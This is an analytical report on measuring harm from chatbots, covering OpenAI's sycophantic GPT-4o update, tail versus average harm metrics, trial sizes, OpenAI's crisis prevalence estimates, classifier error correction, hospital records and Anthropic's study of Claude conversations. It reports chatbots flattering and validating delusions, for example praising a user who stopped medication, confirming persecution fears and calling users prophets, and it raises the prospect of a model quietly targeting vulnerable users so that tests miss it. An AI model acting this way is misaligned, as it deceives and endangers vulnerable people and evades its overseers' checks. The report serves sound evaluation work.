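The experiment made targeting fairly easy because each user's background information hinted at the vulnerability. A real chatbot would have to infer it from the conversation or from stored memories of earlier ones. There is no evidence that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable users. But if a future update did, most users would have nothing to complain about, and a public outcry like the one that got HH withdrawn in a weekend would probably not happen. A sycophancy test would also miss the problem unless some of its simulated users resembled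 the vulnerable ones.

### What harm the update caused

The update's dangerous replies are well documented. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law collected examples reported by users. In one, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Some of these users may have been testing the chatbot, as the one with the cereal cafe was, and the examples don't show what happened to anyone afterwards.

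Harm to a particular person is much harder to connect to the update. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in April 2025, had begun talking about suicide with ChatGPT in March, so HH can't have started those conversations. Brooks's delusion began after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these crises to HH.

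Later lawsuits make broader claims. One from December 2025 alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. These allegations concern OpenAI's products over a much longer period than the few days when HH was the default.

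HH still probably harmed some people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a very rare effect could have reached thousands of them. But drift seems to take weeks, and HH was in use for less than a week, so GG, which was in use for much longer, may well have done more damage.

OpenAI is in the best position to find out whether the update caused delusion or dependence. If it assigned users to the A/B test at random, as is standard, it could compare how many in each group later showed signs of either. A difference would be good evidence that the update was responsible, though the groups may have been too small for one to show up.

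### Five ways to measure harm

Suppose OpenAI had been able to give each user a harm score, from 0 for no harm upward, and had wanted to use the scores to choose between two versions. There are at least five ways to summarise them:

- **Mean harm** is the total of all the scores divided by the number of users.
- **The share above a threshold** is the proportion of users whose score exceeds some cutoff for severe harm.
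- **A percentile** is the score that a given percentage of users do not exceed. In finance, where the scores are losses, this is called value at risk.
- **Expected shortfall** is the mean among a chosen worst-off fraction of users, such as the worst-off 1%.
- **The share of harm borne by the worst-off** is their total harm divided by everyone's.

The last four are tail metrics, which measure how the worst-affected users fare. Expected shortfall also comes from finance. *Beyond P-Values*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, recommends it because a few catastrophic errors may account for much of the harm to patients.

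An invented example with a million users shows how the five can conflict. With Model A, every user has a harm score of 1. With Model B, 999,000 users have a score of 0.9 and the other 1,000 have a score of 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean harm | 1 | 0.949 | B |
| Share of users above 10 | 0% | 0.1% | A |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 0.9 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst-off 1% | 1 | 5.81 | A |
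| Expected shortfall, worst-off 0.1% | 1 | 50 | A |
| Share of harm borne by the worst-off 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.3% | A |

Model B has the lower mean because it reduces harm by 0.1 for each of 999,000 people, a total of 99,900, and increases it by 49 for each of the other 1,000, a total of 49,000. A company that looked only at the mean would release Model B and report a 5% reduction in harm.

The 99th percentile is no better here, although people often use it to look at extremes. The badly affected users are 0.1% of the total and all lie above the 99th percentile, so their scores could rise from 50 to 5,000 without changing it. The 99.95th percentile would be 50, but the company would have to know roughly how small the affected group was to choose it.

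Expected shortfall takes account of how badly off people are, but it also depends on the fraction chosen. Among the worst-off 1%, the 1,000 badly affected users are mixed with 9,000 ordinary ones, which brings the average down to 5.81. For the worst-off 5% it is only 1.88. There is also a trap in the usual formula, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives as

ES = E[*L* | *L* ≥ VaR]

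Here *L* is a user's loss (or harm), VaR is the chosen percentile, and E[ ] means the average over users who meet the condition. In Model B the 99th percentile is 0.9, and every user scores at least that. The formula therefore averages over all million users and gives 0.949, the ordinary mean. When many users have the same score, it is safer to rank all users and average over exactly the worst-off 1%.

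The share of users above a threshold does not measure how far above it they are, but it is the easiest tail metric to calculate from yes-or-no classifiers.

For the share of harm borne by the worst-off, Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula that amounts to this:

share of harm = *q* × (mean among the worst-off fraction *q*) ÷ (mean among everyone)

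In Model B, the worst-off 1,000 users bear 0.001 × 50 ÷ 0.949, or 5.3%, of all harm. This share can be a badly misleading target. If a new version raised harm for each of the other 999,000 users from 0.9 to 5 and left the worst-off 1,000 at 50, the worst-off would bear only 1% of all harm. The measure would improve even though almost everyone was worse off and the rest were no better off.

### How many users a trial needs

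A tail metric is useful before a release only if a trial can include enough affected people to measure it. Suppose a company has a perfect classifier and wants to know whether an update increases the share of users in crisis. It gives the update to one group, or arm, and the old version to another of the same size. For the starting rate, it uses OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% of weekly users. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

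*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets significance at 5%, so that a trial of two equally harmful versions would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets power at 80%, the chance of detecting the change if it is real.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity, assuming the same error rates in both arms.

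| Change in the share of users in crisis | Users per arm, perfect classifier | Users per arm, imperfect classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles, to 0.14% | 34,000 | 440,000 |
| Rises by half, to 0.105% | 110,000 | 1.7 million |
| Rises by a tenth, to 0.077% | 2.4 million | 43 million |

The required sample size grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a doubling, the trial would compare about 24 cases in one arm with 48 in the other. The imperfect classifier would add about 340 false flags to each arm of that size, so a trial using it would need 13 times as many people.

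OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so it could have run a trial large enough to detect a doubling, even if that took 440,000 people per arm. Running it for long enough would have been harder, because a person who takes a month to develop a delusion won't be a case after a week, however many people are in the trial. One solution is to keep a random group of users on the old version for some weeks after the release and continue comparing them with users on the new one. This delays the update's benefits for that group but protects them if the update is harmful.

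A trial can also do harm. If the update doubled the rate, giving it to 34,000 people would put about 24 more of them in crisis. That is a reason to check the results during the trial and stop early if they look bad. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, though, unless the company sets a stricter standard for each one.

### The case for averages

Averages over all users are much more stable than measures of the worst-off few. With 34,000 users per arm, a company could detect a rise from 70% to 71% in the share of people who like the replies, but it could detect a rise in the share who are in crisis only if that share at least doubled. Expected shortfall for the worst-off 0.1% of an arm would be an average over 34 people. If reviewers changed one of those people's scores from 50 to 500, expected shortfall would rise by about 13 points, while the mean for the whole arm would rise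 by about 0.013.

Small samples can also underestimate the share of harm borne by the worst-off, because they usually miss the most extreme cases. Taleb and Douady showed this with simulations of a distribution in which extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total, as with wealth. The top 1% held 65.8% of the total, but the average estimate was 40.5% from samples of a thousand and 58.1% from samples of a million. If harm from chatbots were distributed like this, it would seem more concentrated after a full release than in the trial, even if nothing had changed. A scale with a fixed maximum would limit the problem, but it would treat everyone at the maximum as equally badly off.

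Averages over replies are also easy to compute, because nobody has to link a user's conversations. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) at LinkedIn add that averages are simple and easy to scale up to a total for the whole site.

In practice, averages and tail metrics often agree. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used language models to score the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and compared each model's mean harm with its expected shortfall for the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a worse expected shortfall (3.78 against 3.50). They present this as evidence that averages hide the worst failures, but these are the only two models that rank differently on the two measures, and the difference between them is small. The results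 give some support for relying on averages, though the study compared prompts, not users, and so didn't measure harm that develops in a user over weeks.

Tail metrics also depend heavily on the severity scale. In the invented example, the 1,000 badly affected users have a score of 50 because someone decided that their harm was 50 times as bad as a score of 1. If it were more than about 101 times as bad, Model B would also have the higher mean, and the average alone would be enough to reject it. So part of the disagreement between averages and tail metrics is about how bad a psychotic episode is compared with a slightly worse answer, and a company that set the scale honestly might have less need for a separate tail metric. *R-BED* recommends calculating expected shortfall only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, and otherwise testing specific bad scenarios. No company has published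 such a distribution for chatbot users. For now, the share of users above a threshold is probably the most practical tail metric, because it requires agreement only on what counts as severe.

A company can use both kinds of measure. For over a year, Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked every experiment at LinkedIn for its effect on inequality between users as well as on the average. Changes that made no difference on average often helped some users and hurt others, usually unintentionally. LinkedIn cancelled one feature after such a finding. But they were measuring how much people used the site, which is far easier to record than a rare psychiatric crisis.

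Averages can include benefits, which a measure of the worst-off leaves out. A company that cared only about the worst-affected 0.1% could improve its results on that measure by making ChatGPT refuse all personal conversation, but everyone who finds those conversations helpful would lose them. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and many protested. Some of them may have been dependent on it and others may have just liked it better, but both groups would have given it similar approval ratings.

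## OpenAI's 2025 estimate of users in crisis

On 27 October 2025, six months after it withdrew HH, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis in their messages. The estimates appeared in a post titled *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's total at the time of about 800 million weekly users.

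| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is less than three million. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but counted messages with even an implicit sign of suicidal thoughts.

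The other two rows don't quite match delusion and dependence. In OpenAI's scheme for sorting conversations, an isolated delusion is classed as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania. The 0.07% covers only possible emergencies related to those two, so it may leave out people like those in the King's College London cases, who had delusions but no other symptoms of psychosis. For attachment, the criterion is harm to relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence. But the published figure is for "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and many people could be very fond of ChatGPT without being harmed.

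Comparing the columns gives a rough idea of how many worrying messages each affected user sends. The share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users. If the average user sent 30 messages a week (an invented number), the average affected user would send about four with such signs, though rounding in the published figures means it could be two or six. Someone as absorbed as Brooks might send hundreds. Either most of the 560,000 are much less absorbed than he was, or the group includes a few people like him and a great many who sent one or two worrying messages.

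### From one week to a year

The October figures are compatible with very different yearly totals, depending on how long each person shows signs. At a constant 560,000 people a week, the yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week. It would be about four million if each episode lasted eight weeks, as long as the Danish student's intense use, and 29 million if each person showed signs for exactly one week.

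The figures also don't measure drift. The 0.07% could include a person in the eighth week of a decline, a person who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and a person who sent one strange message on a bad night. It would probably not include the Danish student in his first week. To measure drift, OpenAI would have to link each user's conversations over time and count how many users showed no signs in January but did in March.

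The figures also don't show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. With 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT would receive messages from many people in crisis even if it never harmed anyone.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

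OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results considerably. In a footnote, it explains that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it doesn't give its recall or specificity, or make clear whether 0.07% is the share of users its system flagged or an estimate corrected for errors.

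If the published figures are raw, the true ones could be very different. Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct such figures when they know a classifier's recall and specificity. It takes the share of users flagged, subtracts the share that would be flagged by mistake if every user were harmless, and divides the result by recall + specificity − 1, mainly to make up for cases the classifier missed. The table applies the formula to a raw rate of 0.15%, with an invented recall of 80% and several invented specificities.

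| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | People, out of 800 million | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 500,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1 million | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.4 million | 93% |

Between the second row and the third, the classifier wrongly flags five fewer of every 10,000 harmless users, and the estimate doubles. Recall has less effect. At 99.9% specificity, lowering recall from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 0.063% to 0.083%.

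The 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania is even more fragile. A classifier that wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 harmless users would produce that figure with no true cases. If the figure is the raw share of users flagged, false flags can't exceed 0.07% of users, so specificity must be at least about 99.93%. Even with specificity that high, precision, the share of flagged users who are true cases, could be almost anything.

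The easiest way to narrow the range is to check a sample of the flagged users, because prevalence also equals the share of users flagged times precision, divided by recall. Reviewers who read the chats of 200 flagged users should find about 67 true cases if specificity is 99.9% and 133 if it is 99.95%. To tell those two specificities apart using harmless users instead, they would need to read the chats of roughly 20,000 people. OpenAI may well have done a check like this, but it has not published one for these figures.

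### Hard test conversations

Such messages are so rare that it is also hard to test whether ChatGPT replies well to people in crisis. At the October rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations picked as likely to go wrong. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use.

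In the October post, OpenAI reported three kinds of results for an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. A language model graded replies to more than 1,000 hard conversations on each topic. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies with those of older models. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in real conversations failed to comply fully with its guidelines.

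| Topic | Hard tests: share of good replies, August to October | Clinicians: fall in poor replies, compared with GPT-4o | Real conversations: fall in poor replies, compared with August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | 80% |

On the first topic, poor replies in the hard tests fell from 73% to 8%. That is a drop of nearly 90%, much larger than on either of the other measures, probably partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. A test made of one model's failures is unusually hard for that model, and a new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would score better. The GPT-4o column also uses a different model for comparison, so the three columns wouldn't match even if every measurement were perfect.

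OpenAI's headline claim, a 65% to 80% fall in inadequate replies, comes from the last column. It describes only ChatGPT's replies, so as many users as before could be in crisis. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

It also doesn't show who received the better replies. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 poor replies in a week, 900 of them to 900 different people and 100 to one person deep in a delusion. An update that cut the 900 to 250 and left the other 100 unchanged would reduce poor replies by 65%, but the person with the delusion would still receive 100 of them, now more than a quarter of the total instead of a tenth. OpenAI could check for this by reporting how many users received, say, ten or more poor replies in a week.

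Better scores on hard tests don't always mean better replies in ordinary use either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the October post, reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on the hard mental health tests but seemed slightly better in a trial with real users. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests for emotional reliance but clearly better with real users. Most of the live results had wide margins of error because poor replies were rare and the trials were small.

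A later OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the problem more systematically. It examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance. These cases concerned content such as hate speech and extremism rather than delusion or emotional reliance, so the hard tests may do better or worse at predicting changes in those two.

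OpenAI still has good reason to keep the hard tests. A model that fails a conversation like the Danish student's in testing would probably fail it in real use, and the tests were never meant to estimate how often things go wrong. OpenAI also tested long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and estimated that its latest models replied reliably in over 95% of them. The company had previously found its models less dependable in long conversations, where much of the reported harm occurred.

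### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI asked clinicians whether chatbot replies were desirable, and pairs of clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability. If each question had a right answer and the clinicians made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 82% to 87% of the time.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

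kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians called half of all replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's post doesn't give the split, so it is hard to tell whether the clinicians agreed moderately well or barely more than they would have by chance.

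Mistakes like these can make a real improvement look smaller. If the share of poor replies truly fell from 40% to 15%, a drop of 63%, clinicians who were right 85% of the time would measure a fall from 43% to 25.5%, a drop of only 41%. So the improvement over GPT-4o may be larger than the 39% to 52% that OpenAI's clinicians found. But some disagreement may be about what ChatGPT ought to do, which more data would not settle. As Platformer notes, experts differ over whether to direct people to a hotline or suggest a break, and users can easily ignore both.

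OpenAI reports this agreement only for judgements of ChatGPT's replies. Judging from text whether a user is psychotic is probably at least as hard. In the sample of 200 flagged users, reviewers who were right 85% of the time would report 77 true cases instead of 67, or 123 instead of 133, and could still tell the two specificities apart. But they could not measure recall by reading a random sample of unflagged users. Among 10,000 such users, they would wrongly identify about 1,500 as cases and could not pick out the handful the classifier had really missed. To measure recall this way, OpenAI would need several reviewers per user or a much clearer definition of a case.

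### Are things getting better?

The day after OpenAI published its figures, Steven Adler, the former employee who had analysed Brooks's transcript, criticised them in the New York Times. The newsletter Deepfake Watch quotes his complaint that the company gave them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". A single estimate can't show whether fewer people are in crisis than in April, when HH was in use. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's October post fits that description, since it compares ChatGPT's replies before and after the update but gives no earlier figure for users.

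OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and expects them to change as its definitions and methods improve. It cautions that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Georgetown Law (2025) cites that caution as a weakness and adds that the company did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates.

OpenAI can reasonably improve its classifiers and still compare April with October. It could run the October classifiers on a sample of April conversations, provided it still has them and its privacy rules allow it. Errors would partly cancel if the classifiers made the same mistakes in both months. Williams and colleagues do something similar for replies, by choosing a grading method before a model's release and using it unchanged afterwards.

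A comparison would need the number of people as well as the percentage, because ChatGPT was growing quickly. If 0.1% of 500 million weekly users had shown signs of psychosis or mania in April, that would have been 500,000 people. By October the rate would have fallen by 30%, to 0.07%, but with 800 million weekly users the number of people would have risen to 560,000.

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it has no new estimate of how many users are in crisis. By December 2026 OpenAI did not appear to have published one elsewhere, though it had published more about ChatGPT's replies.

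The most detailed figures are from Williams and colleagues. Before a new model is released, they take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades those replies. After the release, they repeat the grading on real conversations. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 the grader marked as breaking OpenAI's rules on three topics.

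| Topic | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate for emotional reliance rose two-and-a-half-fold, and the forecast was too low by a factor of three. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but GPT-5.4 may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o a few weeks before GPT-5.4 came out, which may have moved some of GPT-4o's most attached users to newer models.

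These figures cover only the Thinking models and users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They are also uncorrected results from the grader, so the rise doesn't necessarily undo the October 2025 improvement, which was in the default model. The 32.1 is also not comparable to the October estimate that 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment. Although the numbers are almost the same, the 32.1 measures bad replies, while the October estimate measures signs of attachment in conversations, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

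OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the share of replies breaking its mental health rules will fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test, which would find about one false change on average across ten topics where nothing had changed. OpenAI adds that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

The GPT-5.5 rate, 0.03%, is about six times the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. OpenAI changed its simulation method considerably between the two measurements, which may account for much of the difference, though replies might have become that much worse. Comparing the published rates to look for a trend would therefore be misleading.

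OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the hard tests. It also warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI does consistently measure each new model against the previous one, but a chain of such comparisons is a poor substitute for measuring the same thing every month.

### Hospital records

Hospital studies instead start with people whom doctors have already judged to be ill. In the Danish study that Aarhus University reported, researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The terms turned up in the notes of 126 patients, and two researchers judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed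 themselves, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their illness or to feel less lonely.

Thirty-eight patients out of 53,974 is 0.07%, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. The Danish figure covers possible harm of every kind among psychiatric patients over nearly three years, while OpenAI's covers all ChatGPT users in one week, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. The eleven Danish patients with delusions are 0.02% of the total, close to the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt.

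If the 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt had shown signs of psychosis or mania at the rate OpenAI estimated for its users, about 150 would have done so in a given week. The researchers found 28 cases in more than three years. This difference doesn't mean that OpenAI's estimate is too high, because the hospital must have treated many people with psychosis whose notes never mentioned a chatbot. OpenAI's classifiers would count such people if their illness showed in their messages. Doctors also rarely asked about chatbots, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a co-author of the Danish study, thinks it found only "the tip of the iceberg". Neither hospital study can measure how common the problem is outside psychiatric care or prove that a chatbot caused anyone's illness.

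Hospital records include the patient's medical history, which chat logs usually lack. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, a significantly higher share than among the other patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports the suggestion that people in a first episode are especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates distorted beliefs. That may be right, but first-episode patients also tend to be young, so they may be more likely to use chatbots, and doctors may ask more questions about a new illness than about one they have treated for years.

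The study also notes that most of the 28 cases appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and links this to the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that link, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

The finding about first episodes is more useful to a company, though it comes from only 17 people. Someone in a first episode usually has no diagnosis to mention and no antipsychotic medication to ask about. A classifier that relied on these clues would tend to find people who already had a psychiatrist and miss those who did not yet know they were ill.

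## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest study of the subject, rated almost 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It describes in detail how the worrying ones unfolded, which OpenAI's October estimate gives little idea of, but unlike that estimate it can't show how many people had them.

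### Measuring potential

Sharma and colleagues study a broader problem than delusion or dependence. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about wildlife than they really do, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

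A transcript seldom shows whether any of this has happened, because it rarely reveals the user's values or what the user did next. The researchers therefore rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

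Anthropic rated conversations for three kinds of risk. Reality distortion potential is the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, for instance because Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying on them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let Claude decide what is right or wrong, and action distortion potential arises when they let it make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

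They also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone on their own but might make disempowerment more likely. These are vulnerability (such as a crisis or severe isolation), attachment to Claude, reliance and dependency, and authority projection, which means treating Claude as a superior. The levels on every scale are none, mild, moderate and severe. The reliance and dependency scale is close to this report's definition of dependence.

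| Level | The user's situation | An example from the classifier's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Uses AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it | Seeks help with a specific task |
| Mild | Checks with AI habitually and feels uneasy without it, but copes | Worries all day after sending one email that the AI hadn't reviewed |
| Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without AI and takes most problems to it first | Comes back three times in a day about the same conflict with a boss |
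| Severe | Cannot function without AI, and often refuses other help | Asks whether to get out of bed, what to wear and what to eat |

The instructions tell the classifier to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable, and not to treat long conversations or frequent use as evidence of dependency. A student who uses Claude heavily to finish a thesis should therefore not be flagged. But some examples in the instructions span months, such as a person with moderate reliance who has had 15 to 20 conversations about the same relationship over three months. The classifier is given only one conversation, so it could recognise this person only if they mentioned the others.

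Reality distortion is the scale closest to delusion, but it covers much more. The distortions were most often about what other people think and feel, as when Claude assured users, based on a glance or an emoji, that someone loved them.

### From 1.5 million conversations to about 1,100

Sharma and colleagues used a cascade, as OpenAI had. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first screened all 1,499,397 conversations and discarded those that were plainly technical or factual. It was instructed to keep any conversation it was unsure about. It also discarded conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers think a chatbot shouldn't empower people to do harm. This step might also discard conversations from a user whose delusion had turned into threats. The screen kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

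Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these on all seven scales. If it rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had actually been affected, such as saying they had acted on a false belief. The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group, to learn what the conversations were like without reading them.

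| Scale | Conversations rated severe |
| --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 |

These figures are from Anthropic's summary of the study. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048%, or about 720, and signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Opus detected no signs of actual value judgement distortion. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

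The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (the figure is closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's description of the chart), compared with under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate. That rate would probably be higher for a chatbot that people used mainly for company, even if it replied exactly as Claude does.

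In one group of severe conversations summarized by Clio, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. They asked "am I crazy?", and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another group, Claude told users that they really were prophets or divine beings. In a group with severe reliance, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

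Another group of users, like Allan Brooks, believed they had made revolutionary discoveries in mathematics or physics. Claude called their work a breakthrough and compared it to PhD-level research. Opus rated this group moderate rather than severe, so a company that looked only at severe conversations might miss people as badly affected as Brooks.

In most of the groups with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew during the conversation. Users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. The other two kinds of potential mostly stayed level. This is evidence of something like drift within single conversations, although Opus judged it from the summaries of 132 groups rather than measuring it message by message.

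The amplifying factors mostly behaved as the researchers expected. The more severe the vulnerability or reliance, the more often a conversation also had moderate or severe potential, so these factors could be useful warning signs. But the same model made all the ratings from the same transcript, and one feature that seemed alarming may have influenced how it rated the others.

### What "within one level" hides

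To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level of 96%. The researchers included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none with severe reality distortion potential.

Accuracy within one level is a weak test of whether a classifier can find severe cases. Severe reality distortion potential is so rare that a classifier could rate every conversation "mild", miss every severe case, and still be within one level on more than 99.9% of ordinary traffic. Rating everything "mild" would work less well on the 50 test conversations, but Sharma and colleagues report accuracy for each scale and not for each level, so it is unclear how often Opus recognised the severe ones.

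Errors of one level can also inflate the count of severe conversations. About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate reality distortion potential, roughly five times as many as had severe potential. If Opus had rated a tenth of the moderate ones severe, they would make up more than half of the 0.076% rated severe. In the validation, each of these errors would have counted as a rating within one level.

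Larger errors would matter even if they were rare. Wrongly rating 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations severe would produce 1,102 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 rated severe in total. A check of 50 conversations can't rule that out, because even if Opus had wrongly rated none of them severe, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

The study contains one clear example of false flags. Authority projection means that the user treats Claude as a superior, and the instructions say to rate it "none" when the roles are reversed. Yet among the 539 flagged conversations that the researchers analysed, the second most common pattern was users placing themselves above Claude, for example by making it call them "Master".

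The check on the classifier for actual harm was weaker. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of known examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false flags would have found many more cases than it did. That is reasonable, but this classifier ran only on conversations that Opus had already picked out. About 7,200 of those had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If those were the only ones it examined for actual distortion, wrongly flagging one in ten would produce the whole 0.048%.

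In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the Haiku screen discarded 12% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe. That figure doesn't include cases that both models missed. Haiku kept about 22% of the test conversations, three times the share it kept in ordinary traffic, so its recall on ordinary traffic may be different.

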